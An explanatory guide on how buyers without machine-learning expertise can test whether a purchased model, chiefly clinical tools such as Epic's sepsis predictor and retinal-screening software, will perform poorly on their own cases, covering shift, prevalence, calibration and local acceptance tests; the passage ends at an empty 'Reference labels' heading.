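# How buyers without machine-learning expertise can detect that a purchased model will fail locally

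## What does it mean for a purchased model to fail locally?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from thousands of past cases with known answers, then uses those rules to produce an answer for each new case. A hospital might use one to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a council might use one to sort repair requests by urgency. Many such organisations buy the model from a vendor that built and tested it on cases from elsewhere, and its accuracy can change when it is used on the buyer's own cases.

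The problem is older than the current market. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) recount this history in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* and argue that hospitals should typically expect a model to perform worse at a new site, however carefully the developer worked. The underlying difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is now used on is usually called distribution shift.

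A model fails locally when it performs worse on the buyer's own cases than the buyer needs, whatever it scored elsewhere. Shift, meaning a difference between the buyer's data and the data used to develop the model, is not enough on its own to determine whether the model fails.

### What the buyer has to work with

The buyer enters a case and gets back a score (say, a 37% probability that this patient will return within a month), a label such as "urgent", or a piece of text. The vendor also supplies performance figures but usually keeps the training data and the model's internals, so the buyer cannot check whether its own patients or claimants resemble those in the training data, trace an odd answer to its source, or retrain the model.

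The one direct test left is to compare the model's outputs with reference labels, which are the answers the buyer treats as correct, such as a biopsy result or an inspector's finding. If the model outputs scores, the buyer can calculate every measure described below and try different cut-offs, but if it outputs only labels, the buyer can calculate only the error rates at the cut-off the vendor chose. If it outputs text, which often has no single correct version, someone first has to decide what counts as an error.

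Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software in the United States that includes a predictive tool has had to offer its users 31 "source attributes", among them the tool's intended population, training data, validation and known limits. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, reports that this duty ends on December 28, 2026. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, is ending it through a rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), and presents the rule's cuts as relief for developers and healthcare providers. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, and some objectors answered that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. The objectors have a point, since a buyer can use such a document to guess where its own cases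 differ from the vendor's. A hospital that wants the information after December 2026 will have to require it in the contract. It will still have to measure performance on its own patients, because even a complete set of attributes describes the vendor's cases.

### The basic measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates 32 performance measures with one real model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They were recruited after the developers had collected their own cases.

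For surgeons to act on a probability, the hospital needs a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer. The main measures are calculated from these counts and the underlying scores.

| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
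| Specificity | Share of non-cases it leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random true case scores above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | 0.91 |
| Score calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more cancers than predicted |

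PPV is the share of alerts that are correct, so it comes closest to what staff experience at work. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for patients who have the condition and patients who don't, and nobody knows which group a patient is in when the alert arrives.

A model can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues give the hypothetical example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking and the AUROC of 0.91 would stay the same, but no woman would score above 1%, so the model would flag nobody at a threshold of 10%.

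### A lower figure is not the same as a failure

Whether a purchased model fails locally depends on what the buyer needs as well as how the model performs. Suppose a vendor reports a sensitivity of 92% and a hospital measures 85% on its own patients, with a similar rate of false alarms. If the hospital's present checklist catches 60% of cases, the model is still well worth having despite the drop. If the law or the hospital's own policy requires 90%, the model has failed. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) make the same point about healthcare generally, writing that both data and "definitions of benefit" vary from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues say that there is no value of AUROC, the most widely quoted figure, above which a model becomes useful.

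What can take its place is a statement of how many false alarms a true one is worth. A surgeon who operates at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Net benefit, a measure Van Calster and colleagues recommend, builds that exchange rate into the score. With *t* as the threshold:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ all cases) − (false alerts ÷ all cases) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

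For ADNEX at 10%, this gives 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or about 0.44. Giving every woman the more extensive operation would score about 0.43, and giving it to none would score zero. ADNEX's lead at this threshold is only about 1.4 cancers per 100 women, after accounting for needless operations. But it also beat both alternatives at every threshold the clinicians considered reasonable, from 5% to 40%, even though it underestimated the risk in these patients, so a buyer who looked only at the calibration error might have rejected a useful model.

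The opposite mistake is harder to catch because the figures look right. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted which hospitalised pneumonia patients would die. Its developers had data on patients receiving normal hospital care, but people wanted to know who could safely go home. Pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors were quicker to admit them to intensive care. At home, without that care, they would have been in more danger than the others. A hospital could reproduce the model's original accuracy on its own inpatients and still send the wrong people home by relying on it.

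A drop can also have little to do with the new site, because the vendor's figure may have been too high from the start. Lasko and colleagues describe training data that contain clues to the answer, as when a sepsis model's inputs include antibiotics that doctors had already started for sepsis. They also describe test sets with many easy negative cases, which raise the apparent performance of almost any model. The cause of the drop matters more in a dispute with the vendor over blame than in the decision to use the model, which depends on the local result either way.

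### Four causes

The first possibility is that the buyer's cases differ from those the model was trained on, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a council might buy a pothole detector trained on photographs of dry city streets and use it on wet country lanes. The definition of a pothole is the same, but the photographs look different. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent illnesses such as pneumonia, but an ordinary hospital also scans many non-smokers and people who have recently been ill. More scans selected the same way would not have helped, because they would have left out the same kinds of people.

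Prevalence shift means that the share of true cases changes but the cases look the same. If a model is built in January to recognise influenza from symptoms, a much smaller share of the patients it assesses in July will have influenza, though those who do will cough and run a fever much as before. This is the easiest shift to overlook.

Sometimes the same input has a different correct answer at the buyer's site. One housing office may call a repair urgent if it needs doing within a day, another if it needs doing within a week. A model trained on the first office's decisions will then be wrong at the second, even when tenants send identical letters. Definitions of disease also vary, and a stricter definition of sepsis explains part of the drop in performance of the sepsis model from Epic, a vendor of hospital-record software. Differences in local practice can have the same effect. *Multi-Modal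 FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a paper on a bedside monitoring system, considers a hospital that intervenes earlier than the one where the training data came from. Patients with the same vital signs then deteriorate less often, so the model's probabilities are too high. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this kind of change concept shift and ranks it as the hardest to handle, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers. Handling it requires new labelled examples.

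The last cause is input data in a form the model wasn't built for. Laboratories in some countries report blood glucose in millimoles per litre, while others use milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about 18 times as large. If a hospital sends a normal reading of 5.5 millimoles per litre to a model built for milligrams per decilitre, the model will process it as dangerously low. Reversing the day and month in dates causes similar errors. Using standard codes doesn't guarantee that data will match. Lasko and colleagues note that two institutions using the same coding system for laboratory tests may give equivalent tests different codes. Even with faulty input, the software may well return a normal-looking score. Once someone finds the fault, though, they can fix it with ordinary computer work, without changing the model.

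At a real site, several of these causes usually occur together. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists patient mix, data capture, local information systems, workflow, clinicians' behaviour and changing standards of care among the factors that can change a model's performance after development, and a move to another hospital can alter all of them at once. A powerful model may also have learned clues that exist only where it was trained. Lasko and colleagues give as examples the clinical meaning of a chest X-ray coming from a particular machine, or of a laboratory running a test at the weekend. They know of no experiment that measures how much of the problem comes from developers' avoidable errors and how much from real differences between sites. A buyer who finds a poor local result therefore has no reliable base rate for deciding which cause to check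 first, although broken inputs are the easiest to rule out.

### The same model with fewer true cases

For example, a vendor and a buyer might each run the same model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, on 1,000 cases. The condition it is meant to detect is present in 20% of cases at the vendor's test site and 3% at the buyer's site.

| | Vendor's site (20% true) | Buyer's site (3% true) |
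|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 30 |
| True alerts (80% of true cases) | 160 | 24 |
| False alerts (10% of the rest) | 80 | 97 |
| All alerts | 240 | 121 |
| PPV | 67% | 20% |

With *p* for the share of true cases, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The model still has the sensitivity and specificity the vendor reported, but four in five of its alerts at the buyer's site are false. Overall accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, doesn't reveal this problem. It rises slightly, from 88% to just under 90%, because non-cases make up a larger share of the buyer's population and the model is better at those, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate there.

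The same effect occurs in real models. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 11 teams built models to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that raises the risk of cancer. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.920. About one image in eight in the full test set showed early cancer. At the setting that caught 90% of those images, the model's PPV was 0.320, or roughly two false alarms for each true finding. The organisers then resampled the images to one true case per 100 normal ones, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. The PPV fell to 0.035, or nearly 28 false alarms for each true finding, and no team's model had a higher PPV at that ratio.

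A change in prevalence also makes the scores behind the alerts less reliable. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained models on 30 medical image tasks and then varied the mix of cases. The further the mix moved from the one in development, the worse the score calibration became, and thresholds tuned on the development data no longer gave the best decisions. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it could not reveal either problem. The only local information their proposed correction needs is an estimate of the share of true cases, but fitting it also requires labelled cases from development. Vendors usually keep those to themselves, so the buyer may have to ask the vendor to do it. The correction also assumes that true cases look the same at both sites. If the buyer's true cases are milder, sensitivity will fall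 as well, and the table above will overstate the model's performance.

Whether a PPV of 20%, or four false alerts for each true one, amounts to local failure depends on what staff do in response to an alert. If a nurse takes a second temperature reading, the hospital may gladly accept nine false alerts for each true one. If the patient undergoes an invasive procedure, and the hospital would accept at most three false alerts for each true one, the hospital would do better without the model at this threshold.

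## How often do models do worse at a new site?

Most medical models lose some accuracy when used at a hospital that had no part in building them. The loss is usually small, but a sizeable minority of models lose a lot, and some do as well as before or better. Most of the evidence comes from medicine because hospitals record what happened to their patients, so researchers can check the predictions. Internal validation tests a model on cases set aside from the developer's own data, and external validation tests it on cases from somewhere else. The difference between the two results is the closest thing available to a base rate for local failure, though it includes drops a buyer could accept.

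### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases there and 12% of its alerts were correct. The review also lists AUROCs from nine other hospitals, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis had the two lowest AUROCs.

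Some of the gap came from the stricter definition of sepsis mentioned earlier. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from a University of Michigan health-policy institute, quotes one of the researchers, who accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A hospital that cares about the patient's condition at the bedside would prefer Michigan's definition, but because the definitions differ, 0.63 and 0.76 are not fully comparable.

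In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor, which uses a different type of model and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. Because the sites might choose different thresholds, the researchers compared results using each site's own score for catching 60% of sepsis cases.

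| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out under the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

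Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own. This time, one site scored just below that range and two scored above it, so the vendor's ranking figures held up. Version 1 reached only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the new model is an improvement.

The scores themselves were less consistent between hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, which would miss more than 40% of cases at Michigan. At Emory, it would catch more than 60% but produce more false alerts than a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from a neighbour could therefore get very different results from the same product, even with an excellent AUROC.

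Wong and colleagues suggest that the type of patient explains much of the variation. The model did better at hospitals where more sepsis cases began outside the hospital and came in through the emergency department, and worse at the two large referral centres, whose patients stayed longer and had more complicated illnesses.

These results are favorable to the model in some respects, because all four systems had adjusted it to their own historical patients before using it. The study cannot show how the unadjusted model would have performed. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for that adjustment. MetroHealth saw about three times as many in roughly a year, but a small hospital might need several years to reach 35,000.

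The data also come from after the alerts went live. A doctor who sees an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended partly on such orders, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the switch. The sites had already been getting version 1 alerts through the same workflow, which makes a large effect less likely, but a smaller one remains possible.

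The effect of the exclusions is easier to calculate. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood-count result yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers followed this advice by excluding patients who met the sepsis criteria by then. At Michigan, they were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it gave a usable warning for about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. The missing warnings may have done little harm, since doctors may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help. But a buyer who reads "60% sensitivity" would probably assume that it covered everyone with sepsis.

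### Counting stays and counting alerts

Version 2 calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, so anyone testing it has to decide what counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted cases in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals were running the unadjusted version, and staff could not see the scores.

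The researchers first took one score per stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of cases and raised about six false alarms for each true one.

They then went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUROC averaged 0.62 across the hours, and there were about 24 false alarms for each true one.

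Counting by stay hides many false alarms. If a patient sets off an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert came too early to be useful, but the calculation leaves it out because it falls outside the eight-hour window before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also went home much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise false alarms about them. And ward staff can't pick out the best score from the eight hours before sepsis, because they don't yet know when, or whether, it will begin.

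Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

Wong and colleagues also counted by prediction and got an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, so 0.62 should not be treated as the model's true AUROC. Their sites had adjusted the model, which probably helped. The averaging may matter too, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who were at the same hour of their stay. Giving higher scores early on, when most sepsis appears, therefore did not raise the model's AUROC.

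The right unit for a buyer depends on what staff will do with the output. If a nurse reviews a list of flagged patients once a day, it matters whether the model flags the right patients at some point in their stay. If each alert interrupts a doctor, the count per prediction better reflects the doctor's experience. In Wong and colleagues' figures, the workload was 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted as a success. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.86 even if 24 of every 25 alerts were wrong.

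### Results for other models

The sepsis model was one of Epic's weaker products. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with the company's own figures.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC elsewhere | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
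| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within the coming months or year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, did almost exactly as well on average as Epic had said. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care scored 0.89 in the one study that tested it, compared with Epic's 0.90. The other models' averages were 0.03 to about 0.15 below Epic's figures.

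The averages don't reliably predict how a model will perform at any single hospital. Patel and colleagues calculated that at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even the deterioration model's results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 among seven hospitals in one study. Some of the extreme results come from unusual groups of patients. The readmission model's 0.51, for instance, comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip after leaving hospital.

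Models from many developers that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show a similar pattern. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, seven of which gave an AUROC for both internal and external data. In four of the seven, the model did worse on every external dataset, with losses between about 0.04 and 0.15. One model, tested in China, the United States and the Netherlands, scored 0.86 on both internal and external data, then 0.84 on new patients. A model for children rose from 0.85 to 0.87 at a second hospital. The seventh model scored 0.72 on internal data, 0.58 in an American database and 0.80 in a Chinese hospital.

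*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, which compares an AI system with 26 radiologists, cites a systematic review of medical imaging algorithms in which 80% did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives nearly the same share for what appears to be the same review, and defines a substantial loss as more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer who knows nothing else about an imaging model could reasonably start by assuming a one-in-four chance of a loss that large.

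The type of data also seems to matter. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a review of models that detect Parkinson's disease, lists several that read brain scans or brain-wave recordings and lost little or nothing at a second site. One scan model went from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu. Models that relied on speech or handwriting did much worse. A handwriting model fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on a language they had left out of training, and one speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. This is roughly what one would expect, since handwriting and speech vary with language in a way that brain scans don't, but a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't show it.

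A small average loss can also hide large differences between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pooled studies of models that diagnose lupus, an immune disease. Average sensitivity, the share of true cases a model detects, was 92% in studies with only internal tests and 90% in those with external ones. The paper also estimated that sensitivity in a new external study would probably fall between 32% and 99%. Such a wide range is to be expected with only nine external studies, but it still means a buyer can't rely much on the average.

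### Retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and several companies sell software that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. Researchers have compared competing products on the same patients, and a buyer can learn more from that comparison than from separate studies.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven already had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. Judged against the veterans' service's own graders, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

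Those graders also make mistakes, so experts graded 735 of the screening visits again without seeing the earlier grades. Against this stricter standard, the human graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one algorithm matched them on both. Two others had a higher sensitivity, 93%, but raised more false alarms. The worst result was for the most dangerous stage of the disease. One algorithm missed about 26% of these cases, while the human graders missed none among the readable photographs.

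The veterans' service set the algorithms a harder task than most buyers would. It refers patients with any sign of retinal damage, even a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel, while many health systems wait for moderate damage. At detecting moderate damage, three of the seven algorithms did about as well as the human graders. A hospital that refers patients at that stage could reasonably have bought one of those three, but it would have had trouble identifying them because the researchers had promised the companies anonymity.

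PPV also differed between the two cities for the same software, at 42% to 63% in Seattle and only 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues point to prevalence as a likely cause, with 30% of Seattle's patients and 15% of Atlanta's counted as having the disease. But both percentages include unreadable photographs, which the study treated as needing referral. Without them, about 14% of visits in Seattle and 12% in Atlanta showed retinal damage, so most of the difference in prevalence came from the unreadable photographs. Atlanta routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils and Seattle did not, and 16% of Seattle's visits produced unreadable images, compared with 2% of Atlanta's. A buyer who saw only the PPVs might conclude that the software worked better in Seattle, although the researchers found that it generally did better in Atlanta.

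A later British comparison was more encouraging. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London and published the results for each system by name. Every system caught at least 95% of the cases in the two most serious grades, and the share caught differed little between ethnic groups. None of the companies had trained its system on these images, so the results are good evidence that a purchased model can work well at a new site.

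The systems' false-alarm rates varied far more, from 4% to 61% of people with no visible damage. The English screening programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. On Rudnicka and colleagues' main measure, only one system, from Remidio, would meet both standards. But the researchers wanted software that would clear the healthy patients and leave the rest to human graders. A system with many false alarms is still safe in that role, but it saves less work.

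### Ranking and calibration

AUROC is the most common measure in this literature, partly because researchers can compare it between studies without knowing which threshold each study used. But it measures only how well a model ranks cases, and the evidence suggests that a model's ranking holds up better at a new site than its probabilities do.

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) tested how well models that predict death in intensive care work at new hospitals. Their data covered 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals, but they used only the ten largest hospitals to test transfers between single hospitals. They trained a simple model at each of the ten, using the same number of patients every time, and tested it at the other nine. The median AUROC at the new hospital was 0.80, and the median loss was 0.018. The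 AUROC fell by at least 0.065 in a quarter of the transfers and rose by at least 0.032 in another quarter.

To check the probabilities, the researchers used the calibration slope, which relates a model's predictions to what happened. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

actual log-odds = constant + slope × predicted log-odds

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The median slope at the new hospitals was 0.85, and in a quarter of transfers it was 0.73 or lower. If the constant is zero, a patient with a predicted 5% risk of dying has a real risk of about 8% at a slope of 0.85, and about 10% at 0.73. That difference matters to a doctor using the model to decide who can safely leave intensive care.

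Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four regions and tested each region's model in the other regions. The losses almost vanished, with a median change in AUROC of −0.001 and a median slope of 0.97. Each regional model learned from about three times as many patients as the single-hospital models had, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the variety of hospitals. The result is still a reason for a buyer to prefer a vendor that trained its model at many sites. Pooling did less for fairness. The median difference between racial groups in the share of deaths that the model missed fell from 9 percentage points to 4.

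Poor calibration does the most visible damage when a model flags cases using a fixed threshold. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built several models at one Korean hospital, then tested them at a second Korean hospital and on an American intensive-care database without changing the thresholds. One model, designed to give 48 hours' warning, caught 82% of cases at the first hospital. It caught 51% at the second hospital and 97% in the American data, where it also flagged 35% of the patients without kidney injury. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.76 at the second hospital and 0.85 in the American data, but a buyer who looked only at those figures would not have guessed that sensitivity fell at the second hospital and rose in the American data.

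Few studies check calibration, so there is little evidence that it suffers more than ranking does. Only two of the 13 kidney studies in Bakhit and colleagues' review checked it formally. One found good calibration at every site, and the other found that the model overestimated the risk. Patel and colleagues wanted to include calibration in their comparison of Epic's models but could not, because most of the studies did not report it. A loss of calibration is easier to repair than a loss of ranking if the vendor will recalibrate the model or the buyer can reset the threshold.

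### Which results get published

All these figures depend on who chose to test what, and the biases don't all point the same way.

Some weaknesses in the evidence make models look better than they are. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, and that their own rule of leaving out papers without an AUROC may have removed more of them. Vendors can also decline to take part, and those that expect to do badly have good reason to. Only 5 of the 23 companies that Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues approached completed the American retinal study, even with a promise of anonymity, and 8 of 25 took part in the London one. Many models never get an outside test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers published between 2015 and 2019, found external validation in only 77.

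Other choices can exaggerate the drop. When a study had built several models, Bakhit and colleagues recorded the one that performed best. If a model ranked first at its original hospital partly by luck, it will lose some of its lead at the next one, however similar the two hospitals are. Striking failures of famous products are also easy to publish, and the 2021 sepsis paper got wide attention partly because it reported one.

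The effect of the choice of sites is harder to judge. Large teaching hospitals do much of this research because they have the staff and the data, and Singh and colleagues limited their single-hospital tests to the largest sites to have enough patients. The second sepsis model had its lowest AUROCs at the two referral centres and its highest in the systems that included community hospitals or served poorer patients. If that pattern is common, studies from teaching hospitals may understate how well a model would work at an ordinary one. The medical figures are an even rougher guide for a council or a police force, since none of these studies tested a model outside healthcare.

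## How does a buyer design a local acceptance test?

In an acceptance test, buyers run the model on their own past cases and compare the outputs with reference labels. They write down the pass marks beforehand, so that the result determines whether they accept the model. Hospitals already test new scanners before using them on patients, and Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence in medicine* that hospitals should do the same with AI.

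The procedure has seven steps. Most depend heavily on knowing the work, so a ward manager or housing officer can do much of the design without a statistician.

| Step | Knowledge of the work | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the vendor's evidence | Spotting how the vendor's cases and equipment differ from the buyer's | Little |
| 2. Write down the decision and the unacceptable errors | All of it | None |
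| 3. Draw past cases | Knowing where the records are and what they leave out | Random or consecutive sampling |
| 4. Obtain reference labels | Judging each case | Measuring disagreement |
| 5. Set the threshold | Saying how many false alarms a true one is worth | Using separate cases to set it and to test it |
| 6. Fix the pass marks | Saying what is good enough | Allowing for chance |
| 7. Add difficult and altered cases | Choosing them | Little |

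### What professional guidance asks for

Guidance on testing purchased AI is fairly recent and mostly voluntary. *Quality assurance and training procedures for computer-aided detection and diagnosis systems* (2013), a paper by American medical physicists, noted that there were no quality-assurance requirements for the detection software hospitals were already using. Ten years later, the NHS's *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology* described local validation as essential but not legally required. It recommends testing the software on local data, checking particular groups of patients where possible, and confirming that results arrive in time for the clinic. The American College of Radiology approved its first guidance on imaging AI only in 2026, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

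Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, warns that a product with a CE mark, which shows that it complies with EU rules, may still work poorly on a hospital's own patients and equipment. It says the buyer can test less if another institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable procedures has already validated the system. A system that will act with little human supervision needs a more thorough test.

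Mahmood and colleagues want the vendor to supply reference cases, the expected results, and limits on how far the results may vary. The buyer runs these cases as well as its own. If the software misses the expected results on the vendor's cases, the installation is probably faulty. If it reproduces them but does badly on local cases, the model more likely doesn't suit the site. The buyer can reject the model in either case.

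### The vendor's evidence

The buyer starts by finding out where, when and on whom the vendor tested the model, which cases it excluded, and what it counted as a correct answer. The checklist in *From Pixels to Prediction*, a review of AI that measures muscle and fat on scans, also has entries for documented failures and a log of changes between versions.

Buyers can easily overlook differences in equipment because vendors may list manufacturers rather than the models and software versions buyers need to know. Kheiron, a London company, had trained and tested its breast-screening software, Mia, on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic. Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded that AI had potential as an independent reader across different mammography equipment. The study's corresponding author worked at Kheiron. The screening service in Aberdeen also used Hologic machines, but nobody had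 evaluated Mia on its newer model, the Selenia Dimensions. At the vendor's threshold, Mia would have called back almost half the women there for further tests.

A test can also hide failures by excluding cases the model cannot process. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, started with 28,016 Swiss mammograms but excluded 17% of them. They dropped 4,256 because one site's machine was incompatible with the AI for most of the study, and another 485 because of other technical problems or incomplete images. A sensitivity calculated on the rest doesn't cover those women, just as the Epic figures left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The buyer should count the cases the model cannot process and decide what staff will do with them.

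The buyer should also ask whether the vendor's test cases were meaningfully different from the model's training data. Mahmood and colleagues recount that in 2017 the Argentine province of Salta used an AI tool to identify teenagers at high risk of pregnancy. Independent auditors found that its accuracy figures were too high because its developers had trained and tested it on nearly identical data.

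### The decision and the cases

Before looking at any results, the buyer writes down who will see the output, what they will do with it and which errors would rule the model out. False alarms matter less if people check every flagged case, as in the London retinal study. A council using a model to sort repair requests might accept five ordinary repairs marked urgent for each truly urgent one, but refuse any model that marks a gas leak as routine. Gas leaks may be too rare to affect the model's average score, so the council has to test them separately, in step seven.

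The buyer then selects either every case from a certain period or a random sample. Cases from teaching collections or staff memory are easier to gather, but they tend to be clear examples, on which most models do well. If the condition is rare, a random sample may contain almost no true cases, so the buyer can instead take all the true cases from a longer period and a random sample of the rest. Sensitivity and specificity remain valid, but the buyer must recalculate PPV with the real share of true cases, using the formula given earlier. Choosing the number of cases is a separate statistical problem.

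Recent cases make a better test because equipment and practice change, but their outcomes may not be known yet. A British screening service, for example, has to wait three years, until the next round, to be fairly sure that a woman it cleared did not have cancer. One compromise is to measure the model's accuracy on older cases and use recent ones to check that it flags about the same share of people.

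The vendor must not have seen the test cases. *ESR Essentials*, advice from European imaging specialists, also recommends data independent of the algorithm's development. The Aberdeen researchers let Kheiron run Mia on a secure platform but gave the company no access to the clinical outcomes for the test cases. University data scientists compared the scores with the outcomes in a separate system closed to the company. Few buyers have such facilities. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) proposes that large hospitals build a place to run AI outside their clinical systems, and lists patient privacy, vendors' intellectual property and the differing technical needs of each model as obstacles. A smaller buyer can get much of the same protection by sending the vendor the inputs and withholding the outcomes.

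### Reference labels

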